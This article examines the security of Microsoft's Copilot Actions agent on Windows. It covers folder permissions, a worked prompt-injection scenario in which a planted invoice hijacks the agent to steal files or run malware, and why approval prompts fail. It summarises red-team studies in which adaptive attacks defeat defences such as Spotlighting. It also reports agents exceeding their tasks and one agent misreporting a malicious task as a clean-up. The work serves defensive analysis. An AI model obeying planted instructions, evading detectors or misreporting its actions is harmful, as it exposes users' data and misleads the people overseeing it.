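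| Microsoft's principle | First preview, 17 November | From 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Users approve all requests for their data | The switch gave agents read and write access to six folders | By default, Windows asks before an agent opens them |
| Permissions are granular and specific | All six folders together; the only way to limit access was to turn the feature off | A separate setting for each agent, still covering all six folders |
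| Permissions are time-bound | Access lasted as long as the switch was on | Users can choose "Ask every time", but "Allow Always" has no time limit |
| Users can review and approve a plan | Users could watch, check past steps and take over | Microsoft described no change |

The change of 5 December was an improvement because it gave each agent its own page in Settings, where the user could always allow it into the six known folders, decide on each request, or never allow it in. Someone could let Copilot in and keep another company's agent out, which had been impossible before. Microsoft had announced at Ignite on 18 November that Windows would require consent the first time an agent tried to access sensitive information such as files. The blanket permission for the known folders lasted less than three weeks before test versions of Windows began to replace it.

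The new setting was still coarse, and Microsoft described no way to give an agent access to Downloads but not Documents. In Copilot Actions, a user could attach a single file or folder to a request, but Microsoft did not claim that this prevented the agent from accessing others. Under another principle, agents should access sensitive information, such as credit card data, only in specific situations that the user had authorised. Folder permissions cannot enforce this, because Windows does not identify which files in Documents contain card numbers.

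Some of the principles would be hard to meet in any version. If users had to approve every action, the agent would stop for permission before each click, and doing the job by hand would be quicker. A promise to ask once, on first use, is practical but far weaker than approval of "all queries". Microsoft also wrote that administrators should have no special access to another person's agent, but under its own criteria for Windows, administrators control a device's security and can turn off its protections.

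Microsoft's October post promised that an agent would get only the access a user explicitly gave it, but a few paragraphs later disclosed that the preview would have access to known folders from the start. The company called the feature experimental, offered it only to testers and promised to add finer controls before a general release. It is reasonable to read the principles as goals for that release, but the sentence about approving all requests did not describe how the preview worked on testers' computers, where it had access to real files.

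### One invoice with hidden instructions

Suppose a self-employed decorator turns on the first preview and asks Copilot Actions to sort the invoices in Downloads into a folder for each supplier. Microsoft suggested similar uses for the agent, including organising Downloads and extracting information from PDFs. The agent opens each invoice to find the supplier's name. One of them, from a sender the decorator doesn't recognise, contains hidden instructions. The model follows them, and the consequences depend on what the attacker wants.

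The attacker should be unable to get the passwords saved in the decorator's browser, because browsers keep them in a part of the user's profile that is outside the six known folders and that the agent account has no permission to open. The attacker should also be unable to interfere with a banking website open on the decorator's screen, because the agent is in another session and can't see that window or type into it. The agent also can't turn off the antivirus software or install a program for the whole machine, because both require administrator rights.

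Malware is a harder case because a standard account can run many programs without an administrator's help. The agent might still download and start a malicious one. Unless antivirus software stopped it, the malware could do whatever the agent account could do, including change files in the six folders. It could leave an infected file on the Desktop or replace a document the decorator uses every week. When the decorator opened that file, it would open in the decorator's session with the decorator's permissions, and the separation between the two accounts would no longer help.

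The attacker may want the contents of Documents, which on a computer like this could include tax returns, contracts and a passport scan. Access control lists let the agent read all of them. Under the December design, Windows would have asked for permission first, but the decorator would have granted it because the agent needed it to open Downloads, and the same approval covers Documents. Microsoft did not state how long an approval lasts under "Ask every time", so it is unclear whether Windows would ask again when the agent moved from Downloads to Documents. If it did, the decorator might assume the request was part of the job.

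The agent then has to send the files somewhere. Copilot Actions needs an internet connection because Microsoft built it to use web applications as well as desktop ones. Neither the October post nor the support page mentions any limit on which websites the agent can contact or how much it can upload. By comparison, Microsoft warns users of Windows Sandbox that its network connection is on by default and explains how to turn it off. Microsoft did not announce a way for developers to restrict the network addresses that agent-written code can reach until June 2026, as part of MXC. In the first preview, the decorator's best hope at this stage is that Copilot treats an upload as a sensitive step and asks for approval.

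An attacker could also do damage without sending anything, for instance by using the agent's write access to delete the decorator's photographs or change the bank details on unsent customer invoices. Microsoft's earlier agent for the Settings app could undo any change it made, but Microsoft described no similar feature for files that Copilot Actions had altered, so a decorator without a backup might not get the photographs back.

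After the theft, the log should show that the agent, not the decorator, uploaded the files, which could matter if the files belonged to a client. Microsoft did not explain whether the log would also identify the document the model was processing when it departed from its task. Without that, the decorator might not know which invoice to delete, and could run the same task again with the same result.

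The agent could have done this job with much narrower permissions. It needed only to read and move files in Downloads and connect to the service that runs its model. With those limits, the hidden instructions could still have disrupted the sorting, but they could not have emptied Documents or sent its contents to a stranger. However, the decorator might next ask the agent to email the year's totals to an accountant, which would require access to both Documents and the internet.

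## Security researchers' objections

About a week after Copilot Actions reached its first testers, Shankar Krishnan, a co-founder of the security company PromptArmor, told the cybersecurity news site SC Media that Microsoft's documentation gave "very little meaningful recommendations for customers" on dealing with the risk of attack. He added that access to local files gave a hijacked agent more data to steal and attackers more places to hide their instructions. spatwei reposted the report on Slashdot as *New Agent Workspace feature comes with security warning from Microsoft*.

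Microsoft had told users to supervise the agent and to give it no more access than it needed. But the first preview had a single switch for all six known folders, so home users had no practical way to limit access as advised. The advice was thin partly because users had so few controls. Microsoft could still have suggested precautions that needed no new settings, such as moving tax returns and passport scans out of those folders or keeping a backup where the agent couldn't reach it. The most effective precaution would have been to keep the agent away from files sent by strangers, but that would have ruled out jobs such as sorting invoices.

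PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) later provided the kind of guidance that Krishnan had found missing. It recommends settings for Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that runs in Microsoft's cloud instead of on the user's PC. However, the guide is for security professionals, and most home users lack their training and controls.

In *I get why some people are suddenly freaking out about AI agents*, a TechRadar writer suspected that the advice to "understand the security implications" was a "get-out clause" that left users to judge the risks alone. The writer still found the planning behind the workspace much more convincing than Recall's. In Microsoft's defence, it had published an unusually frank warning about a feature that was off by default and open only to testers. That is a good defence of a preview, but it would be weaker for a general release, when most users will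 never open the support page.

### Whether approval prompts protect people

When a hijacked agent attempts something harmful that its permissions allow, the main remaining defence is a prompt that asks the user to approve the step. Security researchers distrusted such prompts long before agents existed, because people who see many of them learn to click through them. Several studies in 2026 tested whether people do the same with prompts from agents.

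The largest study came from Anthropic, whose programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask people to approve commands one at a time. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers did programming work in a test environment. Partway through, one prompt showed them a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic was defending its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, and the testers risked less than people working on their own computers. These are reasons to doubt the overall rate, but they don't easily explain the decline, since the testers risked equally little at the start of a session.

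Smaller studies support this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who reviewed code from agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments, though some of their growing trust may have been justified. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identified a different problem in 31 of the 290 user reports it analysed, where the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the person's files.

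Many of these users were programmers. Microsoft's home customers probably have more in common with the 113 participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), none of whom worked in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The study did not include an attacker. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

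Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money and deleting things. Windows has offered a similar choice for each agent's folder access since 5 December 2025. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions it was asked about. Overall, it blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. Its members still felt about as much in control as the other participants, so users' sense of control is poor evidence for Microsoft's promise that people who delegate tasks to agents will retain "full control".

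More informative approval prompts help users reject unsafe requests, but they slow decisions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause an agent to copy detailed invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to an auditor whom the user has approved to receive only summary totals. The request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file. With a conventional prompt, volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt repeated the user's original restriction and explained where the file's contents had come from, they still approved 24.2%, and their median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds.

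Watching the agent work, which Microsoft also recommended, may be no more reliable. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 303 people to complete realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, using agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the attack. In some scenarios, technical experts did worse than other participants, apparently because they trusted how the agent worked and paid less attention to its output.

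The best defense of approval prompts is that even a weak check stops some attacks. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* attributes a data leak in Microsoft's cloud agent to emails and Teams messages that the agent could send without approval. Microsoft could also ask for approval less often, and for bigger decisions. Anthropic's users approve 97% of prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Plan approval is still vulnerable to prompt injection, because a user would approve a sensible plan to sort invoices before the agent had opened the one with hidden instructions. The approval protects the user only if the software then holds the agent to the plan.

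Other designs rely less on the user. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic cut Claude Code's prompts by 84% by letting it act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage it can do. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from its experiment. A model in Yan's study flagged all seven excessive actions but could only refer them to the users, who approved 46% of them. An automated check is therefore likely to protect people better if it can refuse an action than if it can only prompt the user.

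### Signal's case against agents in the operating system

The broadest objection came from Signal, the maker of an encrypted messaging app. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, and its vice president of strategy and global affairs, Udbhav Tiwari, presented *AI Agent, AI Spy* on 29 December 2025 at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. They argued that agents built into operating systems take control away from users and from the developers of other apps. They also criticised Google and Apple, but their main example was Microsoft.

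In the transcript published as Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*, Whittaker says that for about 50 years operating systems were a standard set of tools that developers and users could use more or less safely. Signal has to trust the operating system, which handles everything its users type and displays every message they read. She argues that an agentic system would also monitor people, predict what they want and act for them, and that the companies that build it would have ultimate control. She calls this a "velvet glove coup", meaning a takeover that looks peaceful but relies on coercion.

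Whittaker's argument rests on two features of agents. First, they work better with more data, so their makers have a reason to collect as much as possible. She pointed to a Microsoft presentation in which access to emails, chats and files improved Copilot's "contextual awareness". Second, agents are useful because they act without the user approving each step. Booking a trip from Paris to Berlin might take hundreds of operations involving a bank account, a calendar and identity documents. She argued that users cannot meaningfully consent to all of them beforehand, because nobody can predict what the system will do. She compared using an agent to letting in plumbers who keep a copy of the keys and may knock down the walls to reach the pipes.

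One reply is that Windows was hardly neutral before agents, since users were already complaining that it pushed them towards OneDrive and Copilot. Another is that operating systems traditionally decide which programs may open which files, and Microsoft's agent accounts extend that control to agents that people might otherwise run with no restrictions. The second reply is strong, but Microsoft still has a conflict of interest, because it sets the rules for agents on Windows and also makes Copilot, which competes with other agents under those rules.

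### Encrypted messages on a readable screen

Signal uses end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it, and not even Signal can read it in between. But the recipient has to see ordinary text, and the operating system can copy that text from the screen. Tiwari's example was Recall, whose database could include decrypted messages. The database also had a table for the time spent in each app and an unused table that, he said, was clearly for sorting activity into topics such as medical and financial. A person who turns Recall on may record messages from friends who never agreed to it.

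Signal responded by marking its window with the copy-protection setting that Netflix uses to stop people recording films. Tiwari said this was the only option in Microsoft's developer documentation, and he compared it to treating a bullet wound with a bandage. Signal turns the setting on by default in Windows 11, but the setting also prevents people from sharing the Signal window in video calls and interferes with the screen readers that blind users rely on. A Windows update could also stop the setting from working.

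Tiwari said that malware could still steal Recall's data "with marginal effort" after Microsoft's redesign. His evidence was the 2024 TotalRecall script, which predated the new protections and so doesn't show that they failed. But he is right on the more basic point that Recall can make a lasting copy of messages that Signal has worked hard to protect.

The objection applies less directly to Copilot Actions. Microsoft limits the agent's access to the user's desktop and to most programs' data, so an agent sorting invoices shouldn't be able to read Signal messages. It could still open a photo the user saved from Signal to Downloads. The user would have to give up the protection for messages to have the agent read and answer them.

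### Reliability over many steps

Separately from security and privacy, Whittaker also argued that agents are too unreliable for long tasks. She supposed that an agent gets each step of a 30-step task right 95% of the time, a figure she considered generous. If one failed step ruins the whole task, the chance of success is *pⁿ*, where *p* is the chance of getting each step right and *n* is the number of steps. At 95%, a 10-step task succeeds about 60% of the time and a 30-step task about 21%.

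| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Whittaker then said that such a system fails 96 times out of 100. This seems to be a slip, because a 21% success rate means 79 failures, and 96 would fit an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time. The result depends heavily on how accurate each step is. To finish 30 steps 95% of the time, an agent would need about 99.8% accuracy per step.

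The formula doesn't account for agents correcting their own mistakes. For example, an agent that opens the wrong menu can sometimes see this in the next screenshot and close the menu. If an agent corrected four out of five of its mistakes, only 1% of its steps would leave an uncorrected mistake, and its chance of finishing 30 steps would rise from 21% to 74%.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with 99% success per step, and half are hard, with 91%. The average is still 95%, but the agent completes about 40% of its 30-step tasks, because the errors are concentrated in the hard ones. Dependence can also lower the completion rate, if one mistake leads to others or the agent becomes less accurate as a task goes on.

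In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), agents' average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and they rarely recovered from an error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that agents seldom detected their first mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the agents' own records contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The researchers studied only failures, so their figures don't measure how often agents recover and succeed.

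Whittaker cited a Carnegie Mellon University test in which the best models failed 70% of tasks at a simulated company. One agent could not find an employee it needed to message, so it tried to rename another user. Wang and colleagues describe what appears to be the same run, in which the agent changed the name on its own account, sent its question to the wrong colleague and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

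Other results are better than the formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of four lengths. Their average completion rate fell from 76% on short tasks to about 51% on long ones and 52% on very long ones. Applied to that average, the formula would predict about 34% on the long tasks. One model, Qwen3 30B, did worse than predicted, completing 22% of the long tasks instead of 33%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, therefore treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. It concludes that runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

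By the second half of 2026, the best agents were more reliable than Whittaker's example assumed. Anthropic describes a customer whose agents do research overnight and have code changes ready for review in the morning. Such work can take hundreds of steps, and an agent that succeeded at 95% of steps and couldn't recover from mistakes would almost never complete it. These agents must make far fewer mistakes, correct more of them, or both.

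Programming mistakes, however, are unusually easy to catch and undo. Tests reveal many errors, and programmers keep old versions of their files. An agent that puts a family's photographs in the wrong folders may get no sign that anything is wrong, and it cannot take back an email it has sent. The 21% figure no longer describes good agents, but Whittaker's reasoning still applies to mistakes that an agent cannot detect or undo.

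### The remedies Signal proposed

Whittaker proposed three emergency measures, which she called "tourniquets", and said none would solve the underlying problems. One was an end to "reckless deployment". Another would bar agents from an app unless its developer had explicitly opted in through a signed file included with the app. Banks, health services and Signal would then be protected by default, without having to watch for new Windows features and work around each one.

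Microsoft's rules for agent connectors already work somewhat like this, because a developer chooses which functions to offer. But Copilot Actions can also operate an app without the developer's agreement, by looking at the screen and clicking. Requiring that agreement would protect Signal, but it would also let companies decide how people use their own computers. For example, a shop could block agents that compare its prices with a rival's. In the abstract for their talk, Tiwari and Whittaker also proposed letting users grant or deny AI access app by app. That would let people protect sensitive apps without giving every developer a veto.

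The third measure was transparency, meaning better technical documentation and a live record that users could understand without a computer science degree. The record might show that an agent had read a budget spreadsheet or sent a password token to a certain server. In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a blog post named after the talk, LeVasseur (2026) of Internet Safety Labs supported the proposal but doubted that it would help much with software that behaves unpredictably. LeVasseur also feared a "transparency deluge" even harder to follow than today's privacy policies. A record is probably more useful for showing the decorator which files to worry about after an attack than for preventing one.

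The abstract also called for legal protection for researchers who attack these systems, on the grounds that technically informed outrage had made Microsoft redesign Recall.

### Which objections are specific to Windows

Microsoft could fix several of these problems without changing the basic nature of agents. It could give more practical advice, allow access to one folder at a time, set fixed rules for when an agent must ask for permission, and let users block agents from particular apps.

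Other companies' agents can be hijacked too. At the same congress, Rehberger, in *Agentic ProbLLMs*, demonstrated attacks on agents including Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Jules, Amazon Q and ChatGPT Operator. People would also get tired of any company's approval prompts. Whittaker acknowledged that a sandbox could reduce the danger, for instance by limiting an agent to email, but said the result would fall far short of the general-purpose assistant that companies advertise. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found another limit to sandboxes, as some software professionals had seen agents do more than they were asked to without leaving the area they were allowed to work in.

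No researcher appears to have published a flaw in the agent workspace, though few people outside Microsoft had much chance to test it in the first months. Researchers have found flaws in other Windows protections. Neowin's *Google exposes Windows 11 security flaw after Microsoft fails to patch it* describes one that Google's James Forshaw found in Administrator Protection, a feature then in testing that grants administrator powers only when the user confirms with Windows Hello. A program with few privileges could gain those powers by taking over a more trusted program. Microsoft issued a patch on 12 November 2025, but according to Neowin it did not fully fix the flaw. The flaw is not direct evidence about the workspace, but malware downloaded by a hijacked agent could use one like it to escape the limits of the agent's account.

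People who would use an agent anyway are still safer running it under Microsoft's separate agent account than under their own. The objections to prompts and to giving an agent private data apply either way.

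## How often hijacking attacks succeed in tests

No published test appears to measure how often attackers can hijack Copilot Actions. The best evidence comes from experiments on other agents that operate a computer. Researchers hide instructions in material the agent will read, give it an innocent task and count how often it follows the hidden instructions. The published rates range from zero to more than 90% because the researchers tested different models and gave the attacker different amounts of access, information and time.

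### A test on Windows 11

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested agents that could click, type and run commands on a Windows 11 desktop. Each of the 100 tests paired a harmless request, such as renaming a photo, with a harmful goal unknown to the user. The attacker could leave files on the desktop, hide paragraphs in Word documents or add text to the output of the agent's commands. An attack counted as a success only if the agent fully achieved the harmful goal, which a program verified by checking the state of the machine. If the goal was to steal data, the data had to reach a server that the researchers controlled.

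The average success rate was 2.1% against the most resistant agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 14.7% against the least resistant, which ran GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download. Microsoft had warned of data theft and malware, and both occurred in the tests. Among the agents whose results Chen and colleagues broke down by type of harm, malware attacks succeeded 10% to 20% of the time and data theft up to 20%. These figures come from only 20 malware tests and 15 data-theft tests per agent, so a single success changes them by several points. The paper also gives two different overall rates for GPT-5.2, 13% in the main results and 35% in a breakdown that should match them.

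In one case, a user asked an agent running GPT-5.4 to schedule a daily clean-up of temporary files. A planted document and some added text, both disguised as company policy, contained instructions to use a script from the internet. The agent scheduled a task that would download and run the attacker's script every night with the highest privileges on the machine, then told the user it had created the clean-up task. Copilot Actions uses a standard account, so it could not have granted the task those privileges, but it might still have run the script with that account's privileges.

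Chen and colleagues found other evidence that limits on privileges help. Windows displays a dialog before it grants administrator powers, and some attacks failed because the agent never clicked through it. On macOS, where the test machine ran administrator commands without asking for a password, the attack success rate was 16 percentage points higher on average.

The attacker's route mattered even more. In a related test on Linux, Chen and colleagues compared instructions planted in files with instructions planted in tool descriptions, the text that tells a model what a piece of software can do. Against an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, attacks through files succeeded 7.6% of the time and attacks through tool descriptions 92.6%. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 5.1% and 59.3%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 they were 3.8% and zero. A stranger who sends an invoice can attack only through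 the file. Someone who persuades a user to install a malicious MCP server can attack through tool descriptions, so Microsoft's rules on signing and listing agent connectors guard against what may be the more dangerous attack.

Windows was one of the safer settings in the study. Attackers hijacked one agent in 2.1% of attempts on Windows, but in 42.4% of attempts on workflow tasks, which involve services such as email and calendars. Chen and colleagues suggest that these services are easier to exploit because so much communication passes through them. For Windows users, connecting Copilot to an inbox may therefore add more risk than letting it sort local files.

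All these rates probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because an attacker targeting Copilot would refine the attack on Copilot itself. The researchers instead refined each attack on a substitute agent, such as one running GPT-5.1, for up to ten rounds and then replayed it unchanged against other agents.

### Attacks through web pages and shared files

Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, gave the attacker less access and got much higher rates. They connected a Linux desktop to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing service. The attacker could only post text where any visitor could, such as in a forum comment, and could not see or change the user's request. The user asked the agent to find something online and act on it locally, for example by installing a program. The attacker wrote that a harmful step was necessary for the job. Combining nine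 user tasks with 24 harmful goals and four styles of wording produced 864 cases.

A script checked whether the harm had occurred, and an attack counted if it worked in at least one of three runs. Attacks succeeded in 66.2% of cases against GPT-4o, 42.9% against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% against Operator, an OpenAI agent that stops to ask the user about risky steps. Operator's figure assumes that the user always refuses a harmful step when asked, and it rose to 30.9% when Liao and colleagues simulated a user who always approved. The studies of approval prompts suggest that the rate with real users would fall between the two.

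Many of the other attacks failed only because the agents weren't skilled enough to carry them out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to steal a file through the forum or the file-sharing service in about half the cases but never succeeded. Liao and colleagues later ran newer models on 50 of the cases that had worked best for attackers. This time the agents had to find their own way to the page containing the hidden instructions, whereas in the main experiment they had started on it.

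| Agent | Successful attacks in the selected cases |
|---|---|
| Operator, user refuses when asked | 10% |
| Operator, user always approves | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% |

Sonnet 3.7 failed to reach the right page in 15 of its 50 runs, and in seven others it attempted the attack but could not finish. Opus 4.5 rarely had either problem, so it completed more of both the user's tasks and the attacker's. The unreliability that Whittaker criticised had prevented some attacks. Opus 4.6 was at least as capable, but it recognised the hidden instructions as an attack in 25 of 50 cases, compared with three for Opus 4.5.

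These percentages show that in late 2025, when Microsoft published its warning, some of the best available models would carry out an attacker's instructions from start to finish on a working desktop. They don't measure the risk of everyday use, because Liao and colleagues chose the cases for being dangerous.

In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) argued that high rates like these mostly reflect retired models and software-optimised attacks. Hand-written attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 during multi-step web tasks failed in all 140 attempts, so the true success rate for attacks of the same kind is probably below 2.6%. But hand-written attacks on the same two models succeeded up to 100% of the time in programming tasks, where the attacker hid instructions in add-on guides for the agent. Saban concluded that developers had trained the models to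 resist attacks in browsers, where researchers had tested them most, and that the resistance did not carry over.

This may help explain the results of Liao and colleagues, whose attacks also followed a simple template. Their user tasks were installing software, configuring a system and setting up a project, which resemble programming more than ordinary browsing. A general-purpose agent on Windows would do all these kinds of work, so a good score in one is little reassurance about the others.

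### Defences against an attacker who adapts

A fixed test uses a set of attacks written in advance. A developer can block all of them by training the model on similar examples or adding a filter that recognises their wording, without making the model much better at telling the user's instructions from anyone else's. If one version of an attack fails, the attacker can then try another.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested how well 12 published defences withstood attacks that were adapted to beat them. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. Attackers' reported success rates against most of them had been near zero. In one method, a program generated many versions of an attack, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used a language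 model to rewrite the most promising ones, repeating the process until an attack worked or it ran out of attempts. Adaptive attacks like these beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

One of the 12 defenses was Spotlighting, which uses markers to separate trusted instructions from outside material. The attack success rate was as low as 1% with a standard set of attacks but rose above 95% with the adaptive search. This result is directly relevant to Copilot because Microsoft (2025) lists Spotlighting among its protections against prompt injection.

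Besides Spotlighting, Microsoft uses a detector called Prompt Shields, asks for the user's consent, and has fixed rules that block known methods of sending data out, however the attacker words the attack. Nasr and colleagues did not test that combination, but they beat three of four other detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Adding more detectors did not solve the problem. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office notes, which a detector could block only by also blocking many harmless messages.

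People were even better attackers than the software. Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of tests, the participants collectively succeeded on every test, while the search program succeeded 69% of the time.

Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models as web agents on 1,024 tasks. The original attacks succeeded on between 0.49% and 4% of tasks, depending on the model. When the researchers revised the attack after each failure, for up to 64 attempts per task, the rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate on the original attacks, at 0.49%, so that test alone would have ranked it as safer than Sonnet 5, even though the revised attacks succeeded against it more than twice as often.

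Success rates also depended on whether an attack had to make the agent give a false answer or change something in an application. The adapted attacks that required a change succeeded on 8% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5. These figures are more relevant to an agent that can edit and delete files, although a false answer can also do damage, for example by giving the wrong bank details for a supplier.

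### Results for newer models

AI developers now publish some of their own figures in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 showed that attack success rates differed widely between settings. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model worked through a graphical interface, as Copilot Actions does, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

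Claude Opus 5 did much better in July. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) that attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also beat Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, which Anthropic had described a month earlier as having the lowest success rate yet for attacks on Gray Swan's test.

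OpenAI has also reported progress, but less against the kind of attack that matters for desktop agents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low failure rate when the attack came directly through the chat and a higher one when it came through tools and outside content. For a desktop agent, outside content could include an invoice from a stranger. In December 2025, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

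Attack success rates have therefore fallen for the best models, and by a lot when the test stays the same. For example, they fell from 5.5% to 2.0% on Gray Swan's test, and from 83% to 50% between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic's zero is harder to interpret. It applies to browsers, where Saban found that models were already unusually resistant, and even there the adapted attacks in *BrowseSafe++* later succeeded against Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, on nearly a third of tasks. The sample of 129 scenarios is also small, and if each counts as one trial, the method behind Saban's 2.6% limit gives an upper limit of about 2.8%.

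Microsoft does not appear to have published comparable rates for the model and safeguards in Copilot Actions, so Windows users cannot assume that the agent on their PC is as resistant as Opus 5 or as vulnerable as the models of 2025.

### Low rates and many attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once, so the overall chance of success can be higher than a per-attempt rate of 1% or 2%. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is *1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

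*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) provides realistic values for *p*. In a public contest, 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in settings that included computer use. An attempt counted as a success only if the model did something harmful and also met a condition about concealing it. The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. Unlike most real attackers, the contestants could see the model's entire conversation, which gave them an advantage.

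Each attempt against the most resistant model in the contest has a 99.5% chance of failing. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Attacks on Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, which is about 0.135% per attempt if every attempt is equally likely to succeed.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
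|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135% (Opus 5, Gray Swan's test) | 1.3% | 13% | 74% |
| 0.5% (most resistant model in the contest) | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 2.1% (most resistant agent on Windows 11) | 19% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (least resistant model in the contest) | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula overstates the risk when attempts are not independent. At 17.8% per attempt, it predicts that an attacker would succeed against Opus 4.6 about 86% of the time within ten attempts and almost always within 200. Anthropic measured 78.6% after 200. The model apparently fails quickly in some situations and resists in others however often the attacker tries, so the average success rate on a first attempt is a poor guide to the rate on the 200th. The table is best read as an upper estimate for attackers who keep trying similar things, but attackers who learn from each failure may succeed more often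 than it shows.

One person's PC may never receive 1,000 malicious documents, but an attacker can send one document to many people. If 100,000 people let an agent open the same fake invoice and the success rate is 0.135%, the expected number of hijacked agents is 135. This holds even if the attempts are not independent, but it assumes that the attack is as good as those in the test. Most criminals who send mass emails are probably less skilled than Gray Swan's testers.

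A skilled attacker can also practise in private, because anyone can install Windows and run the same agent on their own computer. The attacker can try hundreds of versions of an attack there and send out only the one that works best, so the victims and their antivirus software would never see the failures. The attack might still fail on a victim's machine, where the files, the user's request and perhaps the version of the model are different. Even so, limiting how many attempts an attacker can make against one user helps much less than it does against password guessing, where the attacker cannot test guesses in private first.

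For someone using an agent on Windows in late 2026, any one document is very unlikely to cause a hijack, and most documents contain no attack. The risk is much greater for Microsoft's customers as a group, and for a person targeted by a capable attacker, such as a lawyer or a journalist. The success rates also don't measure harm, which could be severe even from a single hijack.

### Flaws in Microsoft's own Copilot products

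Researchers have also hijacked Microsoft's products outside laboratory tests. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version of the assistant that searches a company's emails and documents. According to Cybersecurity Dive, an attacker could have stolen sensitive data from an organisation just by sending someone an email. Aim Security called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything.

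The attack required the victim to use Copilot later in the normal way. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*, when the victim asked a work question, Copilot could retrieve the attacker's email along with relevant company material and follow the instructions in the email. The data would then leave in a specially made link or image. The instructions got past Microsoft's XPIA defences because they read like a message to a person, which is also how attacks evaded the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested.

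The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the disclosure, so customers did not have to install anything. The company said that no customers were affected and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw. GCVE (2025), a public record of software vulnerabilities, also lists exploitation as "none" in an assessment from 14 June.

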